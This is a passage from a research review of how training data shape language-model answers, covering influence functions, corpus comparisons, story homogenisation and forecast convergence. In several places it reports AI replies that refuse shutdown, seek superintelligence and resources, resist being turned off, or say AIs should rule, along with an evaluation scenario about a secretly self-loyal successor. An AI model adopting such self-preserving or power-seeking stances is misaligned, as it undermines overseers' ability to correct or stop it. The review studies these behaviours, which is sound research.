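Grosse and colleagues took some of their queries from conversations with an early AI research assistant at Anthropic. In one, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, and its reply includes the sentence "I enjoy living and learning and would like to continue doing so". The researchers searched for pretraining passages that made this reply more probable in base models of four sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The passages they show for the smallest and largest models are very different.

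| Model | High-ranking passage | Fiction? | Connection with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | Hal, a spaceship's computer, talks with a crew that is about to leave it behind | Yes, from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* | A machine faces separation and perhaps its end |
| 52 billion | A man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake | Yes | A struggle to survive |
| 52 billion, word-filtered search | The body parts of a chronically ill person argue about getting through the day | An invented dialogue about real illness | Carrying on despite suffering |
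| 810 million | The Anglican Church in America after the Revolution | No | The word "existing" |
| 810 million | A struggling coalition government in Israel | No | The phrase "continue existing" |

All of the smallest model's top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. The largest model's top passages were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often one that wants to survive. This is some of the most direct evidence that fiction affects what a language model writes about AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the reply in the training data, so text matching would have missed this influence.

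Two other replies from the same assistant had a different source. When asked about its goals, the assistant wrote that it aimed to become superintelligent and acquire as many resources as possible. When asked to plan paperclip production "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent", it proposed to defend the factory against attempts to shut it down. The largest model's top passages for both replies were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Many of those for the second reply discussed the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in AI-safety writing. Both replies would also fit in a film about a robot uprising, so a familiar trope in an answer is not enough to show that the model learned it from fiction.

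The rankings also contain a lot of noise. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to describe the six highest-scoring passages for a reply about whether an AI should trade harmlessness for helpfulness. For the largest model, three of the six were about AI. The other three were about emissions trading, a professional internet troll and a slug that believes it is a snail.

Even the top passages had small effects. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a passage multiplies the reply's probability by e, or about 2.7. No passage scored that high for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The passage about AI risk that they show for the reply about superintelligence scored 0.088, enough to raise the reply's probability by about 9%. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the millions of passages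 scanned, or tens of thousands of passages, accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

These results are old, and the four models were small even for 2023. All were smaller than the assistant that wrote the replies, and none had been through post-training. The scores therefore help explain how a base model could come to write such a reply, but not why the finished assistant gave it instead of a more obliging one.

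### Whether the top-ranked documents matter

Hal's appearance at the top of the list is convincing partly because we would expect it, but matching expectations is a poor way to validate a method. Several studies from 2026 use stricter tests.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the top-ranked documents contain what a model needed to learn a particular grammatical construction or fact. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text without the sentences containing that construction or fact. If only the model trained on the full text learned it, that model must have learned it from the deleted sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences near the top.

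They did this far more reliably for some constructions than for others. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. Many of the remaining sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model to prefer "the boy hurt himself" over "the boy hurt herself".

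Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, with the method that was most consistent overall, 19% contained both and another 66% contained only one. Some of the highest-ranked sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23", perhaps because the scoring method gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

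Deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy less than one might expect. Among facts with at least ten supporting sentences in Wikipedia, the full model got 20.5% right, and the model trained without those sentences got 17.3%. Some of this is probably guessing from partial evidence, since a model can learn that "France" is a likely answer to questions about European cities without any training sentence that places Paris in France. These models are far from current ones in size, so the percentages may not carry over. But if a model can get a fact about a capital city right from partial evidence, it could easily produce a forecast the same way.

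The choice of method also affects which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods were based on gradients, models' internal states, embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well, but agreement between types was low and varied from task to task. A BM25 search takes little compute, but it therefore can't replace an influence calculation for identifying the most important documents. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each type captures a different aspect of influence, and the low agreement doesn't show which type is right.

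The most convincing test is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did this with a small model trained on books from Project Gutenberg. Their method makes a generated sentence slightly more probable in one copy of the model and slightly less probable in another, then finds the training passages whose predictions differ most between the two copies. When they retrained without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, the new models predicted the sentence worse than models retrained without the passages chosen by BM25, an embedding method or an existing gradient method. But they tested only four sentences, and the corpus had 2 million tokens, so 100 passages were 0.6% of it.

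Berdoz and colleagues also compared facts with style, using a quicker test. They gave the model one extra training step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence changed. For factual sentences from a Wikipedia model, training on the top passage alone changed the probability by 134%, and training on the top 20 together changed it by 77%. For sentences in a literary style, the change grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that a style usually comes from many passages, whereas a fact may come mostly from one. A forecast could follow either pattern, depending on whether the model learned it from a particular survey report or from a general way of writing about AI.

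Another difficulty is that an influence function explains one exact string of words, and often gives high scores to documents that merely share some of them. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the output in the formula with a concept. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then calculate which training examples would strengthen it. To test this, they fine-tuned models on data in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets in their main experiment. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was 20 times as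 fast and often did about as well as influence functions.

These datasets were small, and half of each was deliberately bad. Pretraining data is harder to work with. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study that tried to make a small model less toxic by deleting influential documents from a corpus of a billion tokens. Deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic language from shared function words and stray words in harmless text. Suppressing only short toxic stretches within documents reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. A whole document may also be the wrong unit for tracing forecasts, since a long article may give a probability in only one sentence.

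### Why a forecast of 10% is hard to trace

The median answer in Kauk's study was a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Neither text matching nor similarity retrieval would show where the model got that figure. Text matching would find "10%" in a vast number of documents about discounts, taxes and battery levels. Searching for a longer phrase, such as "a 10% chance of human extinction", would narrow the results to relevant documents, but the model may have learned the figure from others that use different words. Similarity retrieval would return pages about AI risk, including many that give 5% or 50%.

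Influence functions are better suited to the task in principle, and researchers can apply them to forecasts. Grosse and colleagues, for example, used a query that completes "The most impactful technology in the coming century will be" with "artificial intelligence". A probability is harder to trace, mainly because so many documents are likely to contribute to it.

Suppose documents about AI risk raised the probability of the answer "10%" from 0.1 to 0.5. The logarithm of the probability rose by ln 5, or about 1.61. If 10,000 documents contributed equally and their effects simply add up, each has an influence of 0.00016, and removing one would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.49992. If 20 copies of a memorable quotation had caused the same rise, each copy would have an influence of 0.08, about the same as the high-ranking passage about superintelligence. The 10,000 documents have the same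 total influence as the 20 copies, but their individual scores would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from estimation error.

A larger search would not necessarily help. Ten million passages of 512 tokens make up about 0.17% of a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. A random sample of that size would contain about 17 of the 10,000 documents, with scores too low to stand out. It would probably miss all 20 copies of the quotation, but text matching can search the entire corpus for an exact quotation.

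A fact is easier to trace than a forecast because documents rarely disagree about it. Nearly every page that names the capital of Poland gives Warsaw, but pages about the risk from AI give many different figures. If a model answers "10%", a page that gives 5% could have made that figure less likely while making the model more likely to answer with a percentage. These two effects might nearly cancel, leaving the page with an overall influence score close to zero even though both affected the answer.

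Some of this can be disentangled by comparing two answers. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For a forecast, we could calculate

influence on "10%" − influence on "5%"

for the same prompt. A general article about surveys of AI researchers should raise both answers by similar amounts and largely cancel out. Documents that specifically favour 10% would remain. If these turned out to be about medicine or the weather, the figure might reflect a general habit of using 10% for a small but serious risk. If they were mostly about AI, the model more likely learned the figure from that subject. For two of the four grammatical constructions that Sindlinger and colleagues studied, this kind of subtraction was essential for finding the right sentences.

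Word order could distort the result. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For example, "George Washington was the first President" does little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was". When a model is asked about extinction, the topic comes first and the number follows in the answer, so influence functions might give a low score to a headline such as "10% chance of human extinction, say AI researchers", which puts the number first. Grosse and colleagues point out that full training may carry information across this reversal in ways their method can't detect.

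Researchers could also trace the source of an attitude instead of a number. Using the method of Kowal and colleagues, they could find a direction in a model's activity that distinguishes pessimistic from optimistic statements about AI, then look for the documents that strengthened it. This would combine evidence from thousands of differently worded passages. It would explain why a model leans towards pessimism, but not why it answers 10% rather than 15%.

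Attribution to pretraining data also leaves out post-training, which probably made the models' answers so similar. A complete explanation would have to cover both how "10%" became one of the base model's possible answers and what made it the usual one. Grosse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning is harder to analyse with this approach, because its result depends heavily on what the model had already learned.

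### What closed training data prevent

All of this requires access to the training documents. The developers of most widely used assistants don't publish their training data, and many don't publish the models' parameters either.

Missing parameters are the smaller problem. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies what outsiders can do if they have the training data but not the model. One solution is to train a substitute on the same data. If the substitute shares the real model's basic design (its architecture family), its scores approximate the real model's reasonably well, even if the two differ in size. If the substitute has a different design, the scores don't match, even when it is trained to imitate the real model's outputs.

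Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from networks that had not been trained at all. This could save a lot of computing, but it raises a doubt about what the scores measure. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its scores can reflect only how similar the texts are and how the network's design processes them. Part of a trained model's score may come from the same similarities.

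Researchers who don't have a model's training data cannot rank the documents in it. Zhang and colleagues note that they usually turn to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. A positive result would show that a model could have learned from a survey of AI researchers, but not that the survey affected its forecast. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary that lists the main sources would help researchers judge which kinds of writing a model was trained on, but it would not let them score individual documents.

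Researchers can still study open models such as OLMo, for which both parameters and training data are available. They could put Kauk's question to one of these models, check that it gives a similar answer, and compare the documents that make "10%" more likely with those that make "5%" more likely. The result might apply to commercial assistants to the extent that their developers use the same public web text. It would be less informative about the effects of licensed books, private data and post-training, any of which could have changed the answer. Researchers could also count how often documents in an open corpus express a given view of AI, which is simpler because it requires no influence scores.

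## Whether common content in the training data is common in the answers

Pretraining pushes a model towards what people write, so a view that is common in the training data should also be common in the model's answers. Researchers can test this by counting how often a view appears in each, without estimating the influence of any single document. On political questions, models' answers broadly follow the balance of opinion in their training data. But in stories, some of the names and settings that models use most are rare in the training text that researchers have been able to search. Nobody seems to have done the same count for statements about the future.

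### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models with both surveyed Americans and training corpora. They used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people had answered each question, choosing either the Court's position or the opposite one. The comparison worked as follows:

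1. Put each question to eight post-trained models 30 times at temperature 1, using six prompts that vary the format and the order of the options. The share of answers that support the Court is the model's score for that case.
2. Search five open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for documents about each case, using topic keywords and the names of the parties. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". In Dolma, this produced between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case.
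3. Have the model Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supports the Court's position, from 1 to 5, or mark it as unrelated. Convert the average rating for each case into a probability of support.
4. Calculate the correlation across the 32 cases between each model's scores and each corpus's scores. Do the same for the model and the public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices.

The clearest results come from two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study known to have trained on Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, but did not correlate significantly with any surveyed group. These figures are imprecise because there were only 32 cases. The 95% confidence interval for 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

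A higher correlation with the corpus than with the survey could still be chance. The two correlations also share the model's answers, so they are not independent, and an ordinary test for comparing correlations would be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore used a variant of the Williams test. Let a be the model's correlation with the corpus, b its correlation with the survey, c the correlation between corpus and survey, and n the number of cases. The standard statistic is

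t = (a − b) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + c) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4 ) ]

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. (The paper prints a different correlation in the factor 1 + c, which looks like a misprint.) With 32 cases, t has to exceed about 2.05 for significance at the 5% level. Suppose the corpus and the survey correlate at 0.3. A model that correlates with the corpus at 0.63 then passes only if its correlation with the survey is about 0.27 or lower, so the test detects only large gaps.

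GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo passed the test, but Llama 3 70B did not. Its correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, a rough stand-in for its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the public, but the test could not show that it was closer to the public than to any corpus. It is therefore fair to say that three of the models follow their training data and not the surveys, but this is undecided or doubtful for the rest.

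It is also unclear which text shaped the models' answers. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o was trained on, yet the model's answers matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR better than they matched people's answers. These three corpora have very similar political leanings, so a model trained on one would resemble all three. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match any of the corpora, perhaps because much of its training data was not in English.

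The judge, Llama 3 70B, was also one of the eight models under study. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, which is respectable, since two people's ratings correlated at 0.76 on a smaller sample. But if Llama's leanings affected its ratings of the documents, the corpora would look more like the models than they really are. Human ratings of a larger sample would settle this at fairly little expense.

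Xu and colleagues also looked for a link with post-training data and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against a link, because one of their two datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant, so they could have missed even a link as strong as the one between OLMo and Dolma.

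### Political content at each stage of training

A keyword search finds only documents about chosen topics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, instead drew random samples from the training data of three model families, which they chose because their corpora overlap as little as possible. Language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, Ceron and colleagues then calculated

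stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

They measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across many wordings.

| Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Model | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main pretraining) | 1.77 | OLMo 3, base | 0.92 |
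| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 1.66 | OLMo 3, base | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 6.28 | OLMo 3 after example answers | 0.96 |
| Preference data | 4.46 | OLMo 3 after preference training | 0.93 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.27 | Falcon 2, base | 0.88 |
| The Pile | 2.55 | Pythia, base | 0.66 |

These correlations are higher than those for the Supreme Court cases, but each is calculated from only eight points, and the one for Pythia is not significant. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's base model would probably match the Pile almost as well as it matches Dolma. The study has no human comparison group. If Europeans hold similar views on these eight issues, a model that had learned from opinion polls would produce a similar table.

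The results are more useful for working out when a political leaning first appears. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tested 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models came out left of centre on most of the political tests, while the base models did not. This suggested that the leaning comes from post-training, but the base models gave invalid replies 42% of the time, and Rozado called the comparison inconclusive. Ceron and colleagues used far more samples and found that OLMo's base model already leans in the same direction as the finished assistant, though more weakly.

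Post-training data lean the same way as the pretraining data. Only about 2.5% of post-training documents have a political leaning, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, but those few are much more one-sided. This would help explain why post-trained models in the OpinionQA study put nearly all their probability on one answer. Because both stages lean the same way, a high correlation in an assistant doesn't show which stage produced the opinion.

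### Elias and the lighthouse

In stories, the link between the data and the output is much weaker. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 replies from four models to five bare requests for a story, such as "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the replies: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and the setting "lighthouse", which occurs in just over half of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

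The name "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the model stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It occurs in 26.5% of the model stories, but in only 50 of 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum.

The models differ widely, which can't be seen in the combined figure. Per million words, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used "Elias" 10,752 times and Claude used it 9 times. OLMo 3 allows the fairest comparison with training data because its data are public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

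| Word | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,958 |
| Baker | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 66 |
| Conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

"Elara" is unusually common in the post-training stories, but "lighthouse" is not, and it still appears almost 200 times as often in OLMo's answers as in those stories. "Conductor" appears less often in the answers than in any of OLMo's sources. A word's frequency in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how often OLMo uses it.

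Hamilton and Mimno got these figures by searching the data from each stage of training separately. OLMo 3's pretraining data contain about 3.9 billion documents, 33 million of them marked as literature. Separating fiction from other writing with a classifier they trained raised the rates of some words only slightly. In the post-training data, they found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of these words was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

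The words become more common at each stage but never come close to dominating. Hamilton and Mimno could not explain the remaining gap. Many of the other post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult material, and Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and unsafe content, which leaves the harmless stories. They did not test this idea, and it would not explain why the harmless story is so often about a lighthouse instead of, say, a school or a farm.

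In the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred reply in each pair. Counting lighthouses in the rejected replies might help. If lighthouses are just as common there, training on the pairs would not directly make a model more likely to write about them, but if they are much rarer, even a few hundred pairs could have a large effect.

A later paper, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), describes the 3,053 stories as the source of the pattern. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has retrained OLMo without those stories to see whether the name Elias disappears.

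### How post-training narrows stories

The models' stories have similar plots as well as similar vocabulary. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories that people and ten models wrote from 44 Reddit writing prompts. Each comparison involved choosing which of two stories was closer in plot to a reference story. An automatic method, which agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, made most of the choices.

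When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method usually chose it, in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. When people had written the reference and one of the candidates, the method chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a generic average story. Forecasts can behave the same way because a model that always gives the median estimate will tend to be closer to each expert than the experts are to one another.

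Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when a model's answers lose their variety by comparing 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks. They took 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The version that learns to reason before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety during training on example answers, and almost nothing afterwards. The version that answers directly lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety.

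The difference seems to come from the data. Two other language models had written all the example answers for the reasoning version, while the direct version learned from a broader set. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's output much. In story writing, 16 replies from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and 16 from the finished assistants to about 2.6. But a language model used as a judge preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably just bad writing.

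Replies to questions about contested values lost even more variety. On one set of these questions, the reasoning version's replies were 78% less varied than the base model's. A question about extinction is more like these questions than like a story prompt, and the loss is consistent with the narrow spread of the models' risk estimates.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when four versions of a larger OLMo model continued human stories from *The New Yorker* and two collections of less polished fiction. Human stories alternate between staying on a subject and jumping to a new one. Compared with the *New Yorker* stories themselves, this unevenness was 8% lower in the base model's continuations, 15% lower after training on example answers and about 22% lower after the later stages. Surprise and conflict also became less common, and neutral sentences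 more common. The three kinds of fiction differ greatly in style, but that difference was more than 90% smaller in the finished model's continuations. Post-training isn't responsible for the whole effect, because the base model's continuations were already flatter than the human stories.

Models differ in how their output narrows. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. All 16 used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, and no other model used it in more than 2%. If developers trained on similar web text, family habits like this one more likely come from each developer's own choices of data and post-training. Agreement between developers, as on the risk of extinction, needs a shared cause, which could be pretraining text, similar rating guidelines, or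 example answers written by the same few models.

### Attempts to restore variety

Raising the temperature does not reliably make a model's stories more varied. When Thennal and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the self-similarity of an OLMo model trained only on example answers fell from 99% to 77%, but the versions that had also been through preference training barely changed. Showing each model all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible made its stories less alike, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to human ones.

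Turning off written reasoning doesn't restore much variety either. When Karouzos and colleagues turned it off in the reasoning version of OLMo, they recovered almost no variety, apart from a small gain in stories, and accuracy on hard problems fell sharply. The narrowing therefore comes from the trained model rather than the written reasoning. The models in Kauk's study also gave almost the same risk estimate with and without reasoning.

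Banning the favourite answers simply produces new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, share a first name:

Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the total number of characters, and the sum covers all names. When the prompt banned the known favourite names, other names replaced them, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

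The paper's own method worked far better. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes several sets of names with a probability for each. A program favours the sets whose names have appeared less often. This cut the average probability of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from separating the names from the story and asking for several candidates, which reduced repetition by 89% before the program took past use into account.

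So the models had many other names available but rarely used them. Rhymes in poems were similarly concentrated. In the study by Matthews and Hamilton, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes it used.

Asking for several candidate forecasts, each with a probability, might likewise reveal more of what a model has learned than asking for one forecast many times. The second half of the naming method, in which a program favours fresh answers, would be useless for forecasts. Any fresh name will do for a lighthouse keeper, but favouring fresh estimates of extinction risk would create disagreement unrelated to what anyone believes.

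Developers can also train a model further on human writing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) prepares passages from 150 books, spread evenly across genres, for further pretraining. Ordinary users can't do this, because it requires access to the model's parameters.

### When frequency should predict an answer

Pretraining moves the probability of each continuation towards its frequency in similar contexts, so that frequency matters more than how often the continuation appears overall. For example, "10%" is common in web text, but a base model given a prompt that resembles statements of the chance of human extinction from AI should answer "10%" roughly as often as those statements do.

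Training on example answers teaches the model to imitate those examples instead of web text in general. Frequency still matters, but now it is frequency within a much smaller and often more uniform collection. If most of the examples that discuss AI risk are calm and balanced, the model will learn to be calm and balanced, whatever the web contains.

Preference training and reinforcement learning can break the link with frequency altogether. In the standard formulation, the ideal result of this training is

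new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model sets 1% of its stories in a lighthouse, and these stories earn a reward that is higher than the others' by 5β. Training multiplies the odds of a lighthouse by e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%. If the reward is the same for all settings, the share stays at 1%. A small but consistent preference can therefore make a rare answer the usual one, provided that the model gave it some probability to begin with.

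Under this account, the political results and the story results can also both be true. On political questions, post-training data lean the same way as pretraining data, so training exaggerates the majority view instead of replacing it. Such exaggeration barely lowers the correlation. Suppose that on four questions, the share of documents supporting a position is 60%, 70%, 30% and 40%, and a model supports it 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of the time. The correlation is 0.95, even though the model never expresses the minority view.

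Frequency in the training data may predict some answers about the future better than others. Whether AI will do more good than harm is a question with few possible answers, and training data at every stage may lean toward the same one, so frequency should predict the model's answer fairly well. A request to describe life in 2050 is more like a request for a story, with so many acceptable replies that small preferences can easily decide which one the model gives. Estimates of extinction risk lie somewhere in between, because many numbers are possible but raters would find most of them alarmist or dismissive.

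### How much fiction and futurism open corpora contain

The best available figures for fiction come from the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by topic and format. The table shows the percentage of the corpus under four labels, before and after filtering for educational value and for resemblance to GPT-4 conversations.

| Label | Whole corpus | After the educational filter | After the conversation filter |
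|---|---|---|---|
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Nonfiction writing (format) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Wettig and colleagues show that the choice of filter alone can change the share of creative writing about fourfold. The topic "Literature" can include reviews and essays about books, so it does not measure fiction, which is why Hamilton and Mimno needed their own classifier. Books that developers add from other sources would raise the share of fiction further.

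There are no comparable figures for futurist writing or discussion of AI. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) lists every category in the same scheme, and none is specific to either subject. An essay about superintelligence might be classified as science and technology, software or politics, and its format as a personal blog or a news article.

The Dolma sample that Johnson and colleagues scored for narrative overstates how much narrative Dolma contains. They chose three quarters of the passages because an earlier classifier had found them likely to be narrative. A source's share of the training data is also a poor measure of its effect on the model. *Generative AI & Fictionality* studies this effect directly, by comparing what novels contribute to BERT, an early open model, with what newspapers, Reddit and Wikipedia contribute.

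### Running the method on questions about the future

The Supreme Court method could be adapted to forecasts, and OLMo is the natural model to try first. The questions should include many on which the corpus and the surveys are likely to differ, such as the future of religion, work, space travel and energy as well as AI. News articles often repeat survey results, so the corpus and the survey might correlate at 0.7. If a model correlated with the corpus at 0.6 and with the survey at 0.45, the Williams test would need about 70 questions to detect the difference, so 32 would be too few.

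Finding the right text would be harder than it was for court cases, which have distinctive names. A search for "extinction" and "AI" would return articles about using AI to protect endangered species. Collecting passages would also be better than collecting whole documents.

For each passage, the judge would have to record the event, its date or probability, and who is making the forecast. It would also have to record whether the writer endorses the forecast, quotes it to reject it or gives it to a character, because a novel in which machines conquer the world in 2040 isn't a prediction that they will. If fiction, futurist writing, news, forum posts and survey reports were kept separate, each could be compared with the model's answers. The judge should not be one of the models under study, and people should check a sample of its work for each kind of text.

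The date of the corpus also affects the comparison. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including Reddit, scientific papers, self-published fiction and the general web. The index is limited to text from before 2023 wherever possible, which excludes most text written by chatbots. Such text could make a corpus resemble the models' answers simply because models wrote some of it. But the cut-off also excludes the 2023 survey of AI researchers and most of the public debate that followed ChatGPT. Searching both this index and a newer corpus would show how much the typical forecast changed.

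Finally, the comparison should use whole distributions and include the base model. For the extinction question, researchers could count every probability of extinction given in OLMo's pretraining data, example answers and preference pairs separately, and sample the model after each training stage. If 10% is already the most common figure in the pretraining data and the base model's answers, frequency explains why the answers centre on 10%, and post-training explains only why they vary so little. If 10% first becomes common in the example answers, it probably comes from whoever wrote them. It could also be uncommon in the data at every stage, like the lighthouse, in which case counting would not be enough to explain it.

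## Changing the training data to see whether the answers change

A model's answers can match one part of its training data but come from another. For example, a corpus with many reports of AI risk surveys probably also has many essays and news stories that quote those surveys, so a correlation between the reports and the answers can't show which texts shaped the answers. Researchers can test the effect of the reports by training two models in the same way, except that only one trains on the reports. Any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between training runs then comes from the reports.

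### What a fair comparison needs

The models being compared should have the same design and number of parameters, train on the same amount of text and go through the same post-training. Only the content of the chosen documents should differ. Researchers have to replace those documents with other text rather than just delete them, because a smaller corpus teaches a model less about everything else.

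Extra training of almost any kind may change what a model writes about AI, so comparing a model trained on added documents with an untouched one can be misleading. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a chatbot fine-tuned on insecure computer code that, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, wrote that AIs should rule the world.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being capable or incapable. This design was much cleaner because all six training sets had the same events and questions, so only the belief behind the replies differed. On kinds of question that were not in the training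 data, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral replies did not produce this shift.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters still shifted by 16.5 points, down from 22.0. So a model can absorb an outlook even when the text attributes it to someone else, as fiction usually does.

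### Text about AI that behaves well or badly

Fine-tuning comes late and uses little text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed pretraining itself, to find out whether models that train on descriptions of treacherous AI become more treacherous. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- One trained on ordinary web text, with its usual discussion of AI.
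- One trained on the same text without most of that discussion. A filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, including stories about evil machines, and Tice and colleagues replaced it with repeats of other documents.
- One trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- One trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses the acceptable action, often after considering the harmful one.

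The evaluation has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which would help it keep its goals, gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The score is the percentage of harmful choices, averaged over eight prompt formats that include both orders of the options. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

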